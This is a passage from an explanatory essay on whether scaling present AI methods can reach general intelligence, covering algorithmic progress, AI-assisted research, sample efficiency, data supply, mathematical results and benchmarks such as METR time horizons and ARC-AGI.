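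Alexander's critics, who pointed to GPT-5, have a good case for calling this a new idea. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by using a smaller model and putting more work into the training after pre-training.

But the main ingredient of reasoning training, reinforcement learning, was decades old, and Ho suspects that such training would have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. On this view, reasoning training is another method that developers could use only because they had already built large models.

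The share of progress credited to new ideas also depends on the baseline. Reasoning training was a large change in method from GPT-4, but much of what followed o1 used the same method with more compute and more varied training tasks. Neither comparison shows whether extending that method will overcome the next obstacle.

Reasoning models don't support the prediction that larger pre-training runs would be enough, but they also count against critics who expected the limits of pre-training to hold AI back for decades. By late 2024, laboratories that were already scaling had found a way past some of those limits. People still disagree about how many more additions of this size general intelligence needs, and whether the same laboratories will find them as quickly.

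### Similar results with less compute

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 only months after o1's release and apparently took less compute to train. If so, compute alone does not explain progress. Rapid algorithmic progress accounts for part of the saving. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer who trains a model four months later needs less than half the compute for the same result.

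Another possible explanation is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, an apparent efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But BERT had to be trained first, so the two together took 103% of BERT's training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model.

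Distillation can make an existing ability cheaper to reproduce without helping anyone reach a new one. A laboratory that relies on it can stay a few months behind the leader at a fraction of the cost, but it still needs the leader's models to learn from. Its success would therefore be weak evidence that the leader's spending was unnecessary.

Distillation probably isn't the whole explanation. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress. He also cites an argument by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, that Chinese laboratories have not caught up through distillation alone. Without full records of how each model was trained, outsiders can't tell how much of a result came from a laboratory's own ideas.

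### AI systems as researchers

If general intelligence does need new ideas, large AI systems might find them. Besides writing code, they would have to decide which experiments are worth running and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured these two skills with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and adapting an existing model. The system being tested proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the system interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The 24 human experts had the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

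Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, a model needs about 17 hours on the chip to reach a score that took the expert 40. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so their speed at reaching good solutions has grown much faster than their ability to improve on those solutions.

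Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and classify 540 of the final solutions to see whether models were inventing anything. Most solutions adjusted or combined published methods, and some substantially changed a published method. None contained a major component that was new to the literature. A check of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts also found none.

The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, since 92% of their solutions adjusted or combined existing methods and 8% changed one. The models' failure to invent anything is therefore weak evidence that AI systems can't have fundamental ideas. A short task with a clear score rewards quick adaptation, and people rarely make discoveries under those conditions. The clear score also helps the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an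 earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

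The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought this figure might be lower because the tests may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can't easily judge the estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

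### Whether faster research would sustain itself

A doubled pace is still a long way from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster without needing more chips. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a number called r, the return on research. Each time total research effort doubles, AI becomes 2^r times as efficient, which is four times if r is 2 but only 1.4 times if r is 0.5. Each improvement produces enough extra research to bring the next one sooner if r is above 1, while progress slows as ideas become harder to find if r is below 1. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

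The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that steady progress has required exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. In September he also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's assessment has since made that view harder to defend. The assessment does not refute his estimate, though, because progress can speed up for a while without becoming self-sustaining.

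Scale-dependent methods may strengthen Naam's case. In the past, the same ideas became more valuable as training runs grew, and this made research look more productive than it was. An AI system improving itself on a fixed set of chips would not get that benefit. Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare new methods with last year's rather than with LSTMs. He illustrates the difference with more invented numbers:

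1. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.
2. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient.
3. The company then tries the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that result with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold.

With these numbers, the correction would lower an estimate of r by about a quarter. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, and Davidson asks the companies to publish them.

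Even a large, lasting increase in speed might not lead researchers to a missing idea. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make models "dramatically different in nature".

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because scores on TasteVal have risen quickly.

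AI systems doing research would have the same difficulty with scale that people had. A budget of 40 hours on an H100 allows at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In a run of that size, the method in Davidson's first example would save about a tenth of the compute, so a researcher looking for a breakthrough could easily discard it.

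## How much experience people and machines need to learn

A method that saves compute can still need an enormous amount of data. Current systems are much less sample-efficient than people, meaning they need much more experience to reach a given level of skill. Sutskever and other critics take this gap as a sign that something essential is missing, while Amodei calls it a puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

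### The size of the gap

Children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At that rate, a child has heard roughly 26 million to 91 million words by age 13. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) counts a token as about 0.8 English words, so Kimi K2's training text came to about 12 trillion words, more than 100,000 times what the 13-year-old has heard. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a 2023 competition, put the usual gap between language models and children at three or four orders of magnitude, compared with five for Kimi K2.

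The gap in driving looks similar. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. At 30 miles an hour, the learner covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real mileage is about 130,000 times as great. This overstates the difference, because Waymo's cars could already drive well when they covered many of those miles. New drivers also crash far more often than experienced ones, so 50 hours is enough only to reach a fairly low standard. But even if Waymo had needed just 1% of its real miles, that would be over 1,000 times the learner's mileage.

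### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests how much a model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 100 million words for the main English division and 10 million for a smaller one. Models may go through the text about ten times. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can use other text.

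One test of grammar gives a language model pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and reported that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Children have adult-like grammar by about age five, when Bazin and colleagues estimate they have heard about 50 million words.

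The models do worse on sentences that children rarely hear. To turn "The boy who is laughing is tired" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would ask, "Is the boy who laughing is tired?" On tests of forming questions, models trained on 10 million words did barely better than chance, and training on 50 million words didn't help. The type of text made little difference to grammar. In one experiment, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia.

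The latest entries still do poorly on tests of some other abilities. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word division on 8 September. An automated research system called Qiushi Engine developed the model, which averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from another team. One of the measures tests whether a model can tell what a box contains after reading about objects being moved between boxes. Ten leading entries scored between 17% and 29% on it, when guessing among the five possible answers would give 20%. In the 100-million-word division, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the leaderboard's highest score for elementary knowledge of the world, 59.5%, on a test where guessing would give 50%.

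These results show that, at this scale, present methods are not enough when a model gets only as many words as a child. But the models also get far less computation. Training a typical model of 120 million parameters on ten passes through 100 million words takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a child's brain performs over 100,000 times as much computation in five years. Extra computation may make up for some missing data. In 2024, entries that made more passes through the text did better, which is one reason the organisers introduced the limit on passes. Nobody has shown what a model could learn from 100 million words with as much computation as a brain.

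### Whether sight and touch count as data

Language is only a small part of a child's experience. A child who is awake 12 hours a day has spent about 79 million seconds awake by age five. How much data that represents depends on the unit.

| How to count sight | Five-year-old | Kimi K2's text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens per second, the rate Villalobos and colleagues assume for video | 2.4 billion tokens | 15.5 trillion tokens |
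| One byte per second from each of 2 million optic nerve fibres | 160 trillion bytes | About 60 trillion bytes |

The model has had about 6,500 times as much data as the child by the first count, but less than the child by the second. LeCun has used the second kind of calculation to argue that a four-year-old has taken in more data than the largest language models, so people may not be especially efficient learners.

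This argument is weaker than the number of bytes suggests, because most of them are redundant. A view of a room hardly changes from one second to the next. Children born blind still learn to talk and reason well. They have touch, hearing and people who respond to them, but their success suggests that sight probably doesn't explain most of the efficiency of human language learning.

Adding pictures to child-sized training text has not helped much either. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in BabyLM's text-and-image division beat the organisers' own models. But the test may have been unfair. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) accept that the ready-made image data they supplied may have held entrants back. A model described in one workshop paper did beat theirs by combining words and images differently. Captioned photographs are also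 a poor substitute for what a child sees while moving around and handling things.

Robot developers have begun to collect experience closer to a child's. According to *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026), one company reported using more than a million hours of human video. That is about 45 times as many hours as a five-year-old has been awake, so this system does not look efficient even when we count what the child has seen. But if machines need such experience, developers can record much more of it.

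### Whether evolution counts as earlier training

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents an imaginary debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The believer argues that a newborn is the product of hundreds of millions of years of learning, which evolution has compressed into the genome. A network trained from random parameters has to learn the equivalent of what both evolution and childhood provide, and the believer therefore considers it unfair to compare its training with childhood alone.

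This is a good objection to the raw ratio, but evolution can't account for much specific knowledge. The human genome is less than a thousandth the size of Kimi K2's parameters, even at one byte per parameter, and our ancestors knew nothing about algebra or computer programs. Evolution could have supplied a good learning procedure, useful drives and some inductive biases. This explains why people learn quickly, but it doesn't show that machines already do.

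Noam Chomsky proposed a particularly strong bias of this kind. He argued that children hear too few examples to work out grammar from scratch, so they must be born with constraints on what a human language can be like. The BabyLM models have no such constraints, and their trouble with questions is consistent with his argument. But Bazin and colleagues point out that the failure of current models can't show that every learner needs these constraints.

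The scaling claim depends mainly on whether a large amount of data can replace the missing bias. For grammar it can, since the largest language models have long formed questions correctly. If the same is true of other abilities, machines can learn them without the biases people inherit from evolution, but will need more data than people do.

### Learning from the prompt

It may be better to compare a trained model to an adult than to a baby. An adult learning a new card game already has decades of experience, just as a model already has its training. On this view, a fair comparison counts only the experience each needs once they start reading the rules.

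Models do well on that comparison. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a prompt containing a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Astra's success in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games is stronger and more recent evidence.

A fact can be easier for a language model to learn from a prompt than from training. Patel's sceptic complained that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Models of that period could answer such reversed questions when the original statement was in the prompt. Training adjusted the parameters slightly for each example, and those adjustments often let a model recall the fact in only one direction.

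The comparison has two weaknesses. A model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, whereas the adult will still know the card game next week. Models also seem to need a great deal of training before they can learn from prompts. Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability did not develop reliably in BabyLM models. They cite research showing that induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, appear only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training. Going through 100 million words ten times provides only about 1.25 billion tokens. Children can learn the meaning of a word from one or two examples long before they have heard that much language.

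### Why networks forget

A model has to change its parameters to keep what it learns, and this can damage what it learned earlier. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has learned to output 1 for the inputs (1, 0), using weights of 1 and 0. Its next task is to output 0 for the inputs (1, 1), but it outputs 1. Training lowers both weights by 0.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, which makes the new output correct. But the output for the first task has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

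Weights of 1 and −1 would have given the right answer to both tasks, and alternating between the two examples during training would have produced those weights. Training on the new example alone did nothing to preserve the right answer to the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Developers can reduce it by mixing old data with the new, but then the model has to train on old data every time it learns something new.

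Most products avoid the problem by not changing the model's parameters. They save notes in files, which the model reads when it needs them, or keep a long record of the work in its prompt. These notes and records replace memory for facts, such as a customer's preferences or the reasons for a design decision. Some models can take in a million tokens at once, roughly as many words as a child hears in six weeks to five months. But the model has to process its notes again each time, and notes on how to do a job don't replace practice at it.

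Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning lastingly after its initial training, has improved in experiments. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a language model with many separate memory slots, changing only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the parameters and 71% when they used LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters.

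In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model's ability to learn from its prompt to make lasting changes to the model. The model answers a question without help, and training moves its answer towards the one it would give with a worked example in its prompt. A single model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

Yang and colleagues tried a related safeguard on their BabyLM model. While training it on selected relationships in the text, they penalised changes to its predictions on ordinary inputs. Both runs scored higher than ordinary further training from the same starting model. In separate experiments, they found that a model could recover its performance on familiar items but still fail to apply what it had learned to new ones, so a standard test may miss some forgetting.

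These methods weaken the argument that neural networks can't learn continually, but no one has yet used them to demonstrate a system that gets steadily better at a job for months by updating its own parameters. Until someone does, the scaling claim depends on notes and long prompts being good enough, or on developers retraining models often.

### The supply of human writing

A learner that needs trillions of words can use up what people have written. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in June 2024 that the public stock of usable human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for text quality and for the benefit of training on the same text several times. They gave an 80% chance that training sets would reach the size of the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Silicon Canals and others still cite their estimate.

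The date depends on how developers use the text. A model that used the whole stock with the most efficient balance of text and parameters would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, or 100 times as much as Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that amount in about 2028. But many developers train smaller models on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With five times the usual ratio of text to parameters, they would use up the stock in 2027.

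There is much less text to learn from in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (July 2026) reported that AI companies are also buying used books, 1,000 to a million per order.

Reaching the limit would slow progress from pre-training without stopping it. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the part of the loss due to limited data falls from 0.107 with 6.3 trillion tokens to 0.036 with 300 trillion. Developers could then keep adding parameters, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before levelling off.

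Models can also write their own training material. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from barely filtered web pages, with the newer Qwen3, which learned from huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. This synthetic data works best when a program can discard the wrong answers. Producing text is easy, so the main limit is finding a reliable way to tell which examples are worth learning from.

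Without that selection, rare knowledge can disappear. Suppose an expression appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model that has learned this rate writes 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It would then be missing from the training data of a new model trained only on those sentences, and of later models trained the same way. A 2024 study in *Nature* found this kind of narrowing, called model collapse, when each generation of models was trained indiscriminately on the output of the one before. Another study avoided collapse by keeping the original human data and adding the synthetic data to it. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to preserve human writing, but a weak argument against using synthetic data.

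Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage, because a model can learn from thousands of different attempts at one problem with a checkable answer. In 2023 Patel's sceptic estimated that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. The sceptic added that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities. AI systems have since proved major theorems, even though the estimate was 200 million times the compute used to train Grok 4. The estimate had assumed that models would have to gain nearly all their abilities from pre-training.

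As of late 2026, the shortage of human text is no longer a serious obstacle in mathematics and programming. It still matters for subjects where answers are hard to check and for anything people have rarely written down. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) notes that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language, and a model can't invent accurate records of a dialect or a workplace it has never encountered.

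### When slow learning matters

Poor sample efficiency is less of a handicap for a machine than it would be for a person, because a developer can train a model once and run millions of copies. Suppose a person takes 2,000 hours to learn a job and a machine needs 100,000 times as much practice, or 200 million hours. If the developer has a good simulation of the job, 10,000 copies practising at ten times normal speed could finish in 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. This training might be very expensive, but the developer would pay for it only once.

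The same calculation doesn't apply to work that nobody can simulate. A clinical trial may take years to show whether a treatment helps, and the results of a business decision may depend on a recession that happens once a decade. More chips can't supply 100,000 of these experiences. To do such work well, a machine would have to learn from a few cases, as people do, or carry over skills from tasks it can practise faster. Without human-like efficiency, scaling could be sufficient only if enough of those skills carry over.

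## What present systems can and cannot do

Mathematics suits a learner that needs a lot of practice, because a computer can attempt huge numbers of problems and software can check the answers. AI has also made its most striking advances in mathematics. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

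### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a blow-up in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer, thinner and faster.

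The work took less than a week:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. The agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others tried to disprove it.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, can blow up with no outside force.
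3. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

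The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, as much text as a million 100,000-word books. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would have cost $6.5 million.

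Besides a strong model, this system used long reasoning, outside tools, thousands of agents working in parallel, and a proof checker. These all extend present methods, so the result supports the view that such methods can go very far without a fundamentally new idea. The support is not conclusive, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company trained the model, and the training could have included one.

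People also chose the problem and steered the search. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Credit is disputed because OpenAI began after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been using AI on related equations. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before it was public.

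In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came the same month. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

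Expert steering is not always necessary. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) notes that some people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise. But in each of the famous cases, people had asked the question long before. The results therefore don't meet Hassabis's standard that AI should come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

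Chandra and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do the calculations used in physics research. They asked specialists for 50 problems with unpublished answers that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. One problem required the agent to find a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program to solve them. One of the paper's authors needed about a day for this.

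Every agent attempted the problems twice, once with web search and once without. It could write and run programs both times.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each. The researchers at first marked several more answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked and found errors in their own solutions. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either.

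Each agent had only one run per condition, so small differences between scores could be due to chance. Still, losing web search made surprisingly little difference, given that many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. Pre-training on vast amounts of text therefore still contributes a great deal, even in systems that also depend on reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

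The test covers only the last stage of a physicist's work, after constructing a theory, asking a good question about it, and turning the question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. They report that agents asked to suggest new problems concentrate on details that people find uninteresting, and that agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They stress that their remarks about taste come from experience and conversations, not measurements. As of October 2026, agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

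An agent can also reach the correct final number through a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026) tests agents on 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that change the conditions of the original theory. The agents' failures included missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of the theory, and errors in algebra.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR compares AI systems with people by measuring how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that would take an expert 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

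Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model's odds of success double whenever the task becomes half as long. If it has even odds on a 12-hour task, it has odds of two to one (67%) on a six-hour task and four to one (80%) on a three-hour task. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only three hours. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon.

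Horizons have grown faster than even informed forecasters expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the best model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and she predicted they would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, leaving few long ones to test it on.

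Two re-analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

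Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the length of a task by a given amount does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

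METR extended its tests in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

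Models with long horizons on tests also can't necessarily complete equally long tasks at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation itself. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, which is harder to explain that way.

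### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often people would judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, scored about 21%.

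Fable 5.2 ran at a high-effort setting, which lets a model do more computation before it finishes, so its score depends on extra inference as well as training. It is also an agent, with software tools and many steps to notice and correct mistakes. Supporters of scaling now include all of these in present methods.

A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is hard to explain if AI improves only at mathematics and code. The best agent still fell short of the professional on most projects. In a freelance project, the client also explains at the start what to produce, whereas an employee often has to work that out. This difference may help explain why Fable 5.2 did so well on tests but, like the five other models Hong tested that same month, did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

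### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests were meant to be difficult for the kind of system that scaling produces. Chollet designed the first version to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, and his organisation, ARC Prize, has since made two harder versions.

| Test | What it involves | Human results | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding the rule that changes one coloured grid into another | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
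| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | At least two people solved every puzzle | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Unfamiliar games without instructions | People can solve every game | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and that the organisers kept puzzles that at least two of them could solve. The human results therefore don't show that a typical person would solve every puzzle.

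When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version of its test, language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored less than 10%. ARC Prize said the test revealed missing abilities that do not "spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'". Those gaps have since nearly closed. The Decoder attributes the high scores on the first two versions largely to scaffolding, software around the model that helps it organise its work. ARC Prize was therefore right only if "scaling up" means making a model larger, without adding reasoning and tools.

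The third version was a bigger change. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player has to explore each game, work out its goal, learn how it behaves and plan a series of moves. When ARC Prize (2026) launched this version in March, the best AI scored 0.26%. Its creators took such scores as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new record of 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100%.

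Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness kept only the notes that the model chose to write down, and Astra scored 62.7% with it at the highest effort setting. A second harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. ARC Prize found that Astra scored at least 96.7% with this harness at every effort setting. Preserving earlier reasoning evidently improved the score more than reasoning longer about each move did.

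People disagree about how much help a harness may give. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not software that was built for the test or contains knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses and thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard one. Astra did not fully do so.

Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than the typical successful player among about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI that could finish the games would need much more exploration than a person, and it acknowledged that this prediction had failed. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

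Marcus argues that AI needs symbols, and he was right that explicit symbols are useful for problems like these games. But Astra produced them itself, without a separate symbolic component that people had designed for the games. In its notes, it wrote down the rules of each game and invented a shorthand for its plans, such as extending one mechanism to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2. When ARC Prize let it run code, it also wrote programs to read the board, search for routes and predict the movements of guards.

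Other models' results show that a high score on one version of ARC-AGI does not reliably predict a high score on the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Today's best models could show a similar drop on a future version. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention, in which the system would have no fixed goal by which to judge when it has finished.

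### Guessing when they don't know

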